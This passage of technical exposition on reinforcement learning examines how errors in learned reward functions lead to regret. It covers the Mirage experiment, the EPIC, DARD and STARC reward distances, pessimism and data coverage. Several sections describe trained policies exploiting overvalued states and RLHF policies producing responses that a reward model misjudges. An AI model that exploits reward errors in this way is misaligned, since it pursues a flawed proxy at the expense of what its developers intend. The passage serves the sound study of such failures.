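Neither bound is always tighter. Learned reward 2 overvalues D by 2, which is harmless because the agent takes A. The signed bound excludes that error, but the bound of Buckman and colleagues includes it because it uses the largest overvaluation, wherever that occurs. For learned reward 3, their bound is exact because it accounts for B being nearly as good as A.

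If the learned reward gives A a value of −10 instead of its true 10 and is otherwise correct, the agent takes B and loses 2. If the only error is instead to give D a value of 20 when its true reward is 0, the error is the same size, but the agent takes D and loses 10. Undervaluing a single option can reduce the agent's reward by no more than the gap between that option and the next best, while overvaluing a single option can reduce it by the whole range.

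Having more options widens the difference between the effects of overvaluation and undervaluation. Suppose each bad option independently has a 5% chance of being valued above every good one. With one bad option the agent goes wrong 5% of the time, and with a hundred, more than 99% of the time. Extra good options make undervaluation less likely to do harm. If each of ten equally good options independently has a 50% chance of being badly undervalued, all ten are undervalued only about once in a thousand cases.

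Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks resemble the unfavourable case, with an enormous number of bad policies, a few good ones, and too little data to be sure about most of them. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate is then likely to pick one whose estimate is too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

Undervaluing a transition does more damage when the good policies share it. If every good route crosses one bridge, assigning too low a reward to crossing it makes all of those routes look worse, and the best alternative may be poor.

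### States that no competent policy visits

An error in the learned reward can do harm even in a state that no competent policy visits, where "competent" means doing well by the true reward. In the four-outcome example, no competent policy takes D, the worst outcome, yet the error on D in learned reward 4 lowers the agent's true reward by 10. Training on the learned reward favours states that it overvalues, so the trained policy π̂ may visit such a state often even though every good policy avoids it.

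The conclusion does hold for undervalued states. Suppose the learned reward is correct on every transition that π* makes and never too high elsewhere. The learned return of π* then equals its true return, and no other policy has a learned return above its true return. Since no policy has a higher true return than π*, none has a higher learned return either, and a policy can tie with π* only if their true returns are equal. These errors can be any size, which is why it made no difference how far learned reward 5 underrated D.

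The harm from overvaluing a rarely visited state depends on why visits are rare. Some states are rare because the environment hardly ever produces them. Suppose a landslide blocks a mountain road on at most one trip in 10,000, whatever the driver does, and the learned reward overvalues that outcome by 100. The error raises the expected return of any route by at most 0.01, so a driver who picks the best route under the learned reward loses at most 0.01 in true expected return compared with the best route.

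Other states are rare only because the agents observed so far had no reason to go there. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can earn 1 at every step, for a return of 100. It could instead go to a state ten moves away and stay there forever, but it would earn nothing there or on the way. If the learned reward for each step in that state is 1.1, going there has a learned return of 0.99¹⁰ × 1.1/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 99.5, and the agent stays where it is. At 1.2, the learned return is about 108.5, so the agent goes there and earns nothing instead of 100. If the state accounts for one in 10,000 of the transitions in the test data, an error of 1.2 there adds only 0.00012 to the average error.

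### The Mirage experiment

Gleave and colleagues built a reward function with an error of this kind to test whether measures of distance between reward functions would detect it. In their task, PointMaze, a simulated point must move around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. An agent moving at random rarely reaches the mirage, which is far from the starting point and on the other side of the wall. An expert is even less likely to reach it, because the mirage is not on or near the best path to the goal.

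The researchers used EPIC to measure each reward's distance from the true reward. EPIC runs from 0 to 1 and ignores scaling and potential shaping. Any such measurement needs a coverage distribution, which determines the transitions used to compare the two rewards. The researchers took transitions from three sources: a policy acting at random, an expert policy trained on the true reward, and a mixture with a 5% chance of switching between the two at each step. They then trained nine new policies on each reward, for a million steps each, and measured their return under the true reward.

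The researchers used four learned rewards for comparison. They fitted one directly to values of the true reward and another to comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from demonstrations while training a policy. One of these scored only states, and the other scored states and actions.

| Reward function | Distance, random coverage (× 1/1000) | Distance, expert coverage (× 1/1000) | Distance, mixed coverage (× 1/1000) | True return after training |
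| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Fitted to reward values | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's transitions, Mirage was as close to the true reward as the true reward was to itself, a distance that is not exactly zero because it is estimated from samples. On the random policy's transitions, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any of the four learned rewards, including the two that produced nearly expert behaviour. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, against −5.19 for policies trained on the true reward. Sampling noise does not explain the difference, since the 95% intervals were −32.0 to −28.4 and −6.04 to −4.46.

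The distance of 0.017 under random coverage is uncertain, with an interval from about 0.003 to 0.035, probably because it depends on how many sampled transitions happened to land near the mirage. Mirage was far from the true reward only under the mixture, at a distance of 0.397. The mixture often got around the wall using the expert's moves and then strayed from the goal because of the random ones.

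A different distance would not have solved the problem. The researchers also computed a distance from the correlation between the two rewards' returns over whole episodes, and this distance was below 0.00001 for the expert's episodes and 0.166 for the mixture's.

Spreading the samples as widely as possible did not help either. When Gleave and colleagues drew positions and next positions independently, the EPIC distance of Mirage was 0.00006. Most of those samples were physically impossible jumps, which the researchers say waste probability. They recommend covering the plausible transitions broadly and warn that any method of testing a reward from the outside can only detect errors on transitions included in the test.

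The researchers designed Mirage to defeat these measurements, so it shows that such an error is possible but not how often training produces one. The AIRL rewards are a more natural example. The policies trained alongside them had true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as those from training on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards had returns of −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original policies made but not on those a new policy makes as it learns. Unlike Mirage, both rewards were far from the true one under all three kinds of coverage, so a developer who measured the distances would have seen a problem.

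### Why a low average error is not enough

Gleave and colleagues also proved a bound that shows what the data must cover. Let D be the distribution of transitions on which a developer measures the error, and let K be a number large enough that neither π* nor π̂ is ever more than K times as likely to make a transition, at any time step, as D is to include it. Then

regret ≤ 2K/(1 − γ) × (average absolute error under D).

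This follows from the signed bound if we ignore cancellations between errors and count every error on a transition that either policy makes as harmful. K measures how badly the data under-represent those transitions. In the example of the remote state, π̂ eventually spends all its time on a transition that accounts for one in 10,000 of the transitions in the data, so K is at least 10,000. With an average error of 0.00012, the bound on regret is therefore at least 2 × 10,000 × 100 × 0.00012 = 240, which is consistent with the actual loss of 100.

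In a finite problem, a developer can always keep K finite by sampling every transition equally often. A grid of 100 squares with four moves from each has 40,000 combinations of square, move and next square, so K is at most 40,000. If each move has only one possible result, just 400 of those combinations can occur, and sampling only those reduces the limit to 400.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a learned reward has low error on the data distribution but leads to a policy with large regret. They prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed expected error, however low, there are realistic data distributions under which a mismatch can occur.

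The four-outcome example shows how both results can be true. Suppose D makes up one in 1,000 of the test examples and the other three outcomes share the rest equally. To make the agent prefer D to A, the errors on the two must close a gap of 10. The average error is smallest when the whole error is on D, which gives 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. Making the agent prefer B or C to A would require a much higher average error, because those outcomes are common in the data. Any learned reward with an average error below 0.01 therefore leads to zero regret.

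But accepting an average error of 0.01 is safe only with those data. If D makes up one in 10,000 of the examples, a learned reward that overvalues it by 11 has an average error of 0.0011 and produces the largest possible regret. The acceptable error has to shrink in proportion to the share of the rarest outcome that could attract the agent. If that outcome never appears in the data, errors on it do not affect the measured average, so even a measured error of zero does not guarantee low regret. Any such guarantee has to assume that the data include, at some minimum rate, every transition that might attract the agent. The lay summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes training examples as "unsafe" when they fail to cover important scenarios.

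Fluri and colleagues identify the shift in distribution during training as the main source of mismatch. Developers often try to limit this shift by penalising a policy for moving away from a reference policy, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves an upper bound on regret for such penalised training, with regret measured after subtracting the penalty. The bound depends on how accurate the reward is on the data used to correct it, and on how well those data cover the policies that would result from training on every blend of the learned and true rewards, from entirely learned to entirely true. If one of these policies often produces outputs that are very rare in the data, the bound can become infinite.

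How well the data covers a policy also depends on whether we count whole sequences or single transitions. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the example of an agent with one state and two actions, and data from a policy that chooses between them at random. Any particular sequence of 20 actions occurs about once in a million attempts, but each action makes up half the data. Methods that rely on whole sequences therefore need an enormous amount of data here, while methods that use single transitions do not. Similarly, a learned reward for single transitions can be well tested for a policy nobody has tried, as long as the policy is made up of transitions that are common in the data.

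The rarity of a state offers less protection against reward errors in language models when the reward model gives one score to a whole response, because the response is then a single action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that a policy trained on such a reward model may produce responses that were rare or absent in the original comparisons. A reward model that predicts held-out comparisons well may still score those responses wrongly.

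### Turning overvaluation into undervaluation

Undervaluing a state is harmless if it is not on the best course, so a developer can deliberately lower the estimates wherever data are scarce. Buckman and colleagues call this the pessimism principle. Suppose the comparisons used to train learned reward 4 rarely included D, and the developer subtracts 12 from D and 1 from each of the others. The scores change from 10, 8, 2 and 11 to 9, 7, 1 and −1, and the agent takes A instead of D.

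Pessimism does harm if the data are scarce on the best course itself. Subtracting 12 from A and 1 from the others in the true reward gives −2, 7, 1 and −1, so the agent takes B and loses 2. But a pessimistic agent needs much less data than one that takes the highest estimate. Suppose one policy falls short of the best by 1 and the data determine its value to within 0.5, while the value of another policy is uncertain by 50. For an agent that takes the highest estimate, the guarantee of Buckman and colleagues limits regret to 1 + 0.5 + 50 = 51.5. For a fully pessimistic agent, it limits regret to 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, however uncertain the other policies are. Jiang and Xie call the two requirements all-policy coverage, where the data must be informative about every policy, and single-policy coverage, where data on one good policy are enough.

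Buckman and colleagues tested this in a small grid and in four simplified Atari-style games, using a fixed set of recorded transitions for each. An agent that took the highest estimate did well when the recordings came from varied, exploratory behaviour. It did poorly when they came from an optimal policy, because they gave it little information about the options it should have avoided. The pessimistic agents imitated the recorded policy when it was good and improved on it somewhat when the recordings were more varied. In the game Freeway, however, the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation, while the agent that took the highest estimate came close to the optimum with moderately varied data. In all the experiments the agents had to estimate the consequences of actions as well as the rewards, so the results concern errors in estimated value as a whole.

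Ideally, the amount subtracted would depend on how uncertain each estimate is. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody knew how to calculate that uncertainty for neural networks, so developers instead penalised any departure from the recorded behaviour. That penalty applies even where data are plentiful, and in the paper's analysis it can keep an agent from reaching the best policy however much data it has.

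## Why can a measured distance between two rewards overstate the harm?

Comparing a learned reward with the true one number by number counts differences that cannot affect behaviour, such as a change of units or potential shaping. Researchers have therefore designed distances that discard those differences first, including EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) and STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). All three put both rewards into a standard form (canonicalisation), bring them to the same scale and measure the remaining difference. Gleave and colleagues used EPIC in the Mirage experiment.

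The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a lower EPIC distance from the true reward as a sign of a better reward model. If the coverage is good, a low distance limits the harm a learned reward can do. A high distance is much weaker evidence of harm, because it can come entirely from policies that training would never produce.

### Removing shaping with EPIC

Gleave and colleagues put each reward into standard form by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

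C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is an average over random actions A and random states S and S′, all independent. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and subtracts a constant. If shaping gives s a high potential, it lowers the reward for every move out of s and the average of those rewards by the same amount, so subtracting the average cancels the effect. The term for s′ works the same way.

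In the earlier route example, potential shaping turned true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5 into 9, −9 and 0.5. EPIC also needs rewards for moves that the example does not allow, such as going from the end back to the start. Suppose the true reward for each of those is 0 and the learned reward adds the shaping term to them as well. With all three states equally likely and γ = 0.9, the standard forms are identical:

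| Move | True reward | Learned reward | True, standard form | Learned, standard form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start → middle | 0 | 9 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| middle → end | 1 | −9 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| start → end | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.183 | 0.183 |

For the move from middle to end, the true reward averages 0 for leaving the end, 1/3 for leaving the middle and 1/6 overall, which gives 1 + 0 − 1/3 − 0.9 × 1/6 = 0.517. The learned reward averages 3, −6.67 and −0.17, which gives −9 + 2.7 + 6.67 + 0.15, also 0.517 up to rounding.

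The last step is the Pearson distance,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over the coverage distribution. D is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its correlation with another reward, so this step removes differences of scale. For the shaped reward above, D is 0. Without the first step, it would have been almost 1.

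EPIC does not remove S′-redistribution, so it counts the harmless difference between the two rewards in the earlier traffic-light example. Skalse and colleagues construct two rewards whose EPIC distance is positive even though they rank policies identically in every environment. Both reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and a tiny amount if it moves to another, and the second swaps the two amounts. Under either reward, a policy is better the more often it takes that action.

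The same gap can make EPIC understate harm. Suppose the light is again green 75% of the time. The true reward for crossing the bridge is −101 on green and 299 on red, an average of −1. The learned reward is −99 and 301, an average of +1. If taking another road is worth 0, the agent should avoid the bridge, but the learned reward makes it cross. The two rewards differ by only 2 in each case, so their EPIC distance is close to zero. Skalse and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders even when their EPIC distance is arbitrarily small.

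### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's averages also include moves that no agent can make, because the formula pairs states at random. A learned reward has no training data for these impossible moves, so its values there are arbitrary. Suppose the learned reward in the route example keeps its values of 9, −9 and 0.5 on the three real moves but gives 0 to the other six pairings of states. The EPIC distance, measured over the real moves alone, rises from 0 to 0.99, although only the values of impossible moves have changed. Missing data cause a similar problem, because EPIC needs averages over transitions that the sample may not contain. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) adds further averages to the standard form to make it less sensitive to such gaps. In the paper's experiments, the resulting distance was better at grouping rewards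 by the agent they were inferred from, which is not the same as predicting regret.

DARD deals with the problem by using a model of the environment. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, replace EPIC's standard form with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state that the agent could reach from s in one move, and S″ one that it could reach from s′. The last term can still pair states that no single move connects, but they are usually close together. DARD then takes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does.

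The researchers tested both distances in Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. In Bouncing Balls, they fitted one reward directly to values of a shaped version of the true reward. Measured on transitions from a policy that acted at random, this reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690, about the distance expected for an unrelated reward, and its DARD distance was 0.028. Policies trained on it averaged a return of 12.0, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on the true reward, possibly because the shaping made the task easier to learn.

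In Reacher, EPIC also put two learned rewards in the wrong order. A reward fitted to comparisons was slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted to reward values (0.165 against 0.182), but policies trained on it had a much lower return (32.8 against 82.3). DARD put the two in the right order, at 0.064 and 0.050, though the gap was small for such a large difference in return. In Bouncing Balls, a reward with a larger DARD distance of 0.110 did no harm, so a developer could not have chosen one cut-off that worked for both tasks.

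Wulfe and colleagues report that DARD works badly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward then outweighs the differences between them. They do not prove a bound on regret. Skalse and colleagues add that DARD can still depend on impossible transitions. In their example, an agent cycles through three states whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance.

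### Removing chance differences with STARC

STARC is a family of distances. A developer picks a standard form that removes both potential shaping and S′-redistribution, divides each result by its size, and measures the distance between the two. Skalse and colleagues allow many ways of measuring size and distance. Their main standard form, value-adjusted levelling or VAL, is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)],

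where S′ is the next state that the environment actually produces and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy π. The policy does not have to be a good one.

Suppose π tosses a coin at the start of the route example. Under the true reward, the middle state has a value of 1 and the start has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The standard form is then 0 − 0.7 + 0.9 = 0.2 for the move to the middle, 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 for the direct move to the end, and 1 − 1 = 0 for the move from middle to end. Each figure is how much better or worse the move is than the coin-tossing policy's average from that state. Under the shaped reward, the middle state has a value of −9 and the start still has a value of 0.7, and the standard form is again 0.2, −0.2 and 0. Impossible moves do not enter the calculation, and averaging over S′ removes the difference between green and red lights.

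Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Computing the distance requires the values V^π of one fixed policy π. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is meant to avoid. But because π is fixed, a developer can estimate its values without searching for a better policy.

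### Distance and regret in the four-outcome example

A measured distance can overstate the harm even after every harmless transformation is removed, because a learned reward can rank policies wrongly without changing the one the agent chooses. In the four-outcome example, each choice ends the task, so shaping can only add a constant and the Pearson distance applies directly. If the four outcomes have equal weight, the true rewards of 10, 8, 2 and 0 differ from their mean by 5, 3, −3 and −5. For learned reward 3, the differences are 3, 5, −3 and −5. The correlation is 64/68 = 0.94, and the distance is √(0.06/2) ≈ 0.17.

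| | Learned reward for A, B, C, D | Pearson distance | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25, 21, 9, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10, 8, 0, 2 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 8, 10, 2, 0 | 0.17 | 2 |
| 4 | 10, 8, 2, 11 | 0.62 | 10 |
| 5 | 10, 8, 2, −11 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 6 | 10, 0, 9, 9 | 0.81 | 0 |

The distance handles learned reward 1 correctly, whereas Euclidean error made it look like the worst of the original five. But it gives learned rewards 2 and 3 the same score, although only learned reward 3 causes a loss, and it puts learned reward 5 further from the true reward than either. A new example, learned reward 6, is further still. It underrates B and overrates C and D so much that it correlates negatively with the true reward, but it still ranks A first and regret is zero. The distance nevertheless rates it worse than learned reward 4, which sends the agent to the worst outcome. With VAL and Euclidean norms,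 STARC gives exactly twice these distances, so it has the same problem.

Gleave and colleagues report a similar case on a grid of nine squares. Two rewards had an EPIC distance of 0.27, even though the same policy was best under both when the agent never slipped. They consider this a strength of EPIC, because the best policies differ once the agent can slip.

### What EPIC's bound guarantees

For policies that are optimal under each reward, Gleave and colleagues prove that

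regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ).

D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K is the coverage factor from the previous section. As D approaches zero, so does the greatest possible regret.

The constant can be enormous. With uniform coverage, K is at most |S|²|A|. For 32 states and 4 actions that is 4,096, and with γ = 0.95 the bound becomes

16 × 4,096 × 20 × ‖R‖₂D ≈ 1.3 million × ‖R‖₂D.

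If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 20. If ‖R‖₂ is 1, the bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.000015. If coverage matched the two policies perfectly, K would fall to 1, but D would still have to be below 1/16. The learned rewards in PointMaze that produced nearly expert behaviour had distances of about 0.03 to 0.1, so such a bound could rarely show that a reward is usable, even if the distance had been measured exactly.

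EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can give one in arbitrary environments. In one of their examples, the next state is random whatever the agent does, so if rewards depend only on the state, regret is zero however far apart the rewards are.

### How STARC bounds regret from both sides

Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances give both lower and upper bounds on worst-case regret. This is consistent with the impossibility result because STARC distances depend on the environment. In the environment with random next states, the standard form of both rewards is zero everywhere, so the STARC distance between them is zero.

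But the worst case in the theorem is much broader than the regret of a trained agent. It covers every pair of policies π₁ and π₂ for which the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, and asks how much true return is lost by switching from π₁ to π₂. A distance d is called sound if there is a constant U such that, for all such pairs,

J_R(π₁) − J_R(π₂) ≤ U × (max J_R − min J_R) × d(R, R̂).

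The bracket is the range between the best and worst achievable true returns. The distance is complete if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one such pair loses

L × (max J_R − min J_R) × d(R, R̂) or more.

The full definition of completeness adds a condition for rewards that give every policy the same return. All STARC distances are sound and complete. EPIC is neither, partly because its bound scales with ‖R‖₂, which can be very large even when the range of achievable returns is very small.

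The lower bound comes from the proof of completeness, which treats rewards as vectors, as the earlier argument about hackable rewards did. If a policy's visitation can shift slightly in every direction, then shifting it by a distance h at right angles to the learned reward's vector leaves the learned return unchanged. But it can change the true return by as much as h times the length of the true reward's vector times sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. So even if the angle is small, as long as it is not zero, some pair of policies has the same learned return but different true returns.

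The best corner of the solid of possible visitations, by contrast, can stay the same while the arrow turns a long way. In the four-outcome example, the arrow of learned reward 5 is about 24° away from the true one, and that of learned reward 6 about 109° away, but A is best under both. The policies that lose most are mixtures that an agent maximising the learned reward would have no reason to use:

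| Learned reward | Policy π₁, with its true return | Policy π₂, with its true return | True loss | Regret of the trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% A, 80% C: 3.6 | D: 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 3 | A: 10 | 80% B, 20% D: 6.4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 4 | A: 10 | D: 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 62% A, 38% D: 6.2 | C: 2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 90% A, 10% B: 9.8 | D: 0 | 9.8 | 0 |

The worst loss, as a share of the full range of 10, is always between 1.2 and 2.1 times the Pearson distance. The distance is therefore a good guide to the worst loss over all pairs, but not to the last column. If regret were defined only over policies that are optimal under each reward, no positive L could work, because learned rewards 5 and 6 are at a positive distance from the true reward but lead to no regret.

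Skalse and colleagues say their result essentially settles how to measure the distance between rewards, because any other sound and complete distance agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Those factors can still be large enough that two such distances rank the same learned rewards differently. The claim also depends on their definition of regret, which they call "fairly strong". They suggest a weaker definition might lead to distances that tolerate more errors.

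### How well the distances predict regret in practice

Skalse and colleagues tested how closely 223 distance measures track regret, using 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. Here they counted regret only between policies that were optimal under each reward, which is closer to what a developer wants to know than the worst case in their theorems.

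With Euclidean norms throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with VAL. Eight of the ten best measures used VAL. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered much more for EPIC's standard form, where one combination based on the largest single value lowered the correlation to 0.052.

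These correlations show that distances contain information about regret, even though they can be badly wrong about particular rewards. However, the correlations come from small environments with random rewards, and learned rewards that have passed some quality check may differ from the true reward in less varied ways.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found almost no relationship between reward distance and benchmark score in a more practical setting. The study followed four methods that revise a reward function over several rounds, and measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's reference reward. The rank correlation between this distance and the benchmark score was −0.08 on MT10, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and +0.08 on tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On individual tasks it reached −0.4 and +0.4. The revisions improved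 the trained policies without bringing the reward closer to the reference.

The study took its transitions from a competent policy, so the distances would have missed errors in places that such a policy avoids. Gleave and colleagues warn against such narrow coverage, and broader coverage might have given a stronger correlation. Still, the study shows that researchers can find rewards that train better policies without finding rewards that are closer by EPIC.

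Estimation can also create a distance where there is none. Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two simpler distances in PointMass, a task in which an agent accelerates along a line to reach the middle. For two rewards that differed only by shaping and scale, the estimated EPIC distance was below 0.001. A distance based on the correlation of whole-episode returns was 0.56, because shaping shifts the return by an amount that depends on the starting state, which was random. The other distance, which is found by searching for the closest pair of equivalent rewards, was 0.58 because the search was inexact.

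STARC had a similar problem in the Reacher task, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. A shaped version of the true reward is at distance 0 from it, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward that added a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, so the estimates could still help a developer choose between these rewards, but a developer who rejected every reward above a fixed distance could easily discard the harmless shaped reward.

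The researchers think that the estimates are too high because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. That does not explain why the estimate for the reversed reward is too low, at 1.71 when the true distance with these norms is 2. Independent noise in the two standardised rewards would explain both errors, since it makes any two rewards look less related and pulls the estimate towards √2 ≈ 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards.

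### Measures that consider only the best choice

Some recent work uses measures that ignore most of the policy ordering. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) defines a "best-response distance" for a series of learned rewards. It is the total true reward lost by taking the action each learned reward ranks highest. For a single learned reward and a single choice, this is the regret. The distance is 2 for learned reward 3, 10 for learned reward 4 and 0 for the other four.

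The same paper considers two stricter kinds of measure. The strictest compares the reward values themselves. The other compares policies that choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. If the probability of each outcome is proportional to e raised to its reward, the divergence from the true policy is about 0.0005 for learned reward 2 and 0.0004 for learned reward 5, because the true policy almost never picks C or D. Learned reward 4 causes five times the loss of learned reward 3, but its divergence is lower (1.22 compared with 1.52), because the divergence compares probabilities and does not depend on how bad the new choice is.

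The best-response distance avoids both mistakes, but computing it in a problem with many steps requires finding the best policy for the learned reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects this kind of evaluation because even one round of training takes a lot of computation in its environments, and because their long tasks and continuous states make it infeasible to find a truly optimal policy. It instead uses a score called TAC, which compares how the learned and true rewards rank a large and varied set of trajectories. The paper argues that this is a stronger test than looking only at the top-ranked trajectories.

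### What the broader distances protect against

A measure that covers more than the best policy is useful because an agent may stop training before it reaches the optimum, or settle on a policy that is only locally the best. Suppose an agent starts by choosing B and tries C before A. Under learned reward 6, it will switch from B to C and lose 6, although an agent that compared all four outcomes would lose nothing. A sound distance limits the loss from any switch that raises the learned return, wherever training starts or stops.

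A broad distance is also safer when the true reward is unavailable. Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers could fit a stand-in reward to a large set of human data once, then use it to judge other learned rewards with little effort. EPIC supports this because it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from a learned reward to the true one is at most its distance to the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance to the true reward.

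A stand-in for the true reward can have zero regret and still be unfit for judging other rewards. Suppose the stand-in assigns outcomes A to D rewards of 10, 8, 2 and 9.9. Its regret is zero because an agent trained on it would still choose A. But if designers use it to judge a learned reward that leads the agent to D, they will measure a loss of only 0.1, when the true loss is 10. The Pearson distance between the stand-in and the true reward is 0.57, which is large enough to show the designers that they shouldn't use the stand-in this way.

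## Does a harmless error stay harmless when the environment changes?

An error that changes no decision in one environment can change decisions in another, which is the main objection to ignoring such errors. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. While the agent can reach A, it goes there, as the user wants. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Observing behaviour in the original environment could not have revealed the problem, because every reward that ranks A first produces the same behaviour there.

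The four-outcome example, with true rewards of 10, 8, 2 and 0, shows how regret depends on the available options. In the table, the agent is assumed to pick C when C and D tie.

| | Learned reward for A, B, C, D | Regret with all four | Regret without A | Regret without A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25, 21, 9, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10, 8, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 8, 10, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
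| 4 | 10, 8, 2, 11 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 10, 8, 2, −11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 10, 0, 9, 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Learned reward 6 does no harm until A disappears, and then the agent loses 6 of the 8 still available. Learned reward 3 does harm only while A is available, because its only mistake is to rank B above A. Learned reward 5 causes no loss in any column, but only because each option leads to one outcome with certainty. Given a choice between C and the earlier mixture of 30% A and 70% D, the agent would undervalue the mixture, choose C and lose 1.

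### Path and Cliff

A harmless error can also become harmful when the options stay the same and only the probabilities change. An example is the pair of grid rewards from the last section with an EPIC distance of 0.27, which Gleave and colleagues call Path and Cliff. If the agent never slips, the best policy under both rewards follows the middle row. Cliff gives a penalty of 4 for falling off the edge. If an agent trained on Cliff is likely enough to slip, it should walk along the top row and accept a penalty of 1 to avoid that risk. A developer who compared trained agents' behaviour only on the non-slippery grid could wrongly conclude that the two rewards were equivalent.

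Slipping matters because it changes which states the agent visits. When moves are certain, the best policy never goes over the edge, so an error in the penalty for falling has no effect. Once the agent can slip, walking along the middle row carries some chance of falling and incurring that penalty.

In a simplified version, the agent always loses 1 point on the top row, while on the middle row it falls with probability q and loses 4 points if it does. The middle row is better when q is below 25%. Suppose the learned reward sets the penalty for falling at 2 instead of 4. The agent then takes the middle row until q reaches 50%. Between 25% and 50% this is the wrong choice, and the agent loses on average 4q − 1 points more than it would on the top row, which is 0.6 points when q is 40%. Below 25% and above 50% it still chooses correctly, so as the floor gets more slippery, the same error goes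 from harmless to harmful and back to harmless.

### Reusing learned rewards in an altered maze

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether learned rewards still work when the environment changes. They moved the wall in the PointMaze task so that policies trained in the original maze run straight into it. They then trained new policies in the altered maze, using the rewards learned in the original one. The table gives average true returns. A companion policy is one that AIRL, the adversarial method, trained alongside the reward.

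| Reward function | Companion policy, original maze | New policies, original maze | New policies, altered maze |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward values | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

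The rewards fitted to reward values and to comparisons worked at least as well as the true reward in the altered maze. A learned reward can do better than the true one here because limited training does not always find the best policy.

The AIRL rewards failed in both mazes, so the new wall did not cause the failure. A developer who judged them only by the policies trained alongside them would have approved them.

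The comparison between methods is uneven. The researchers gave the two successful methods a steady supply of fresh data labelled using the true reward, while AIRL had only 100,000 time steps of expert demonstrations. They also tested only one change to the environment, a moved wall. The experiment shows that a reward learned from plentiful data can still work after that change, but not how large a change would make it fail.

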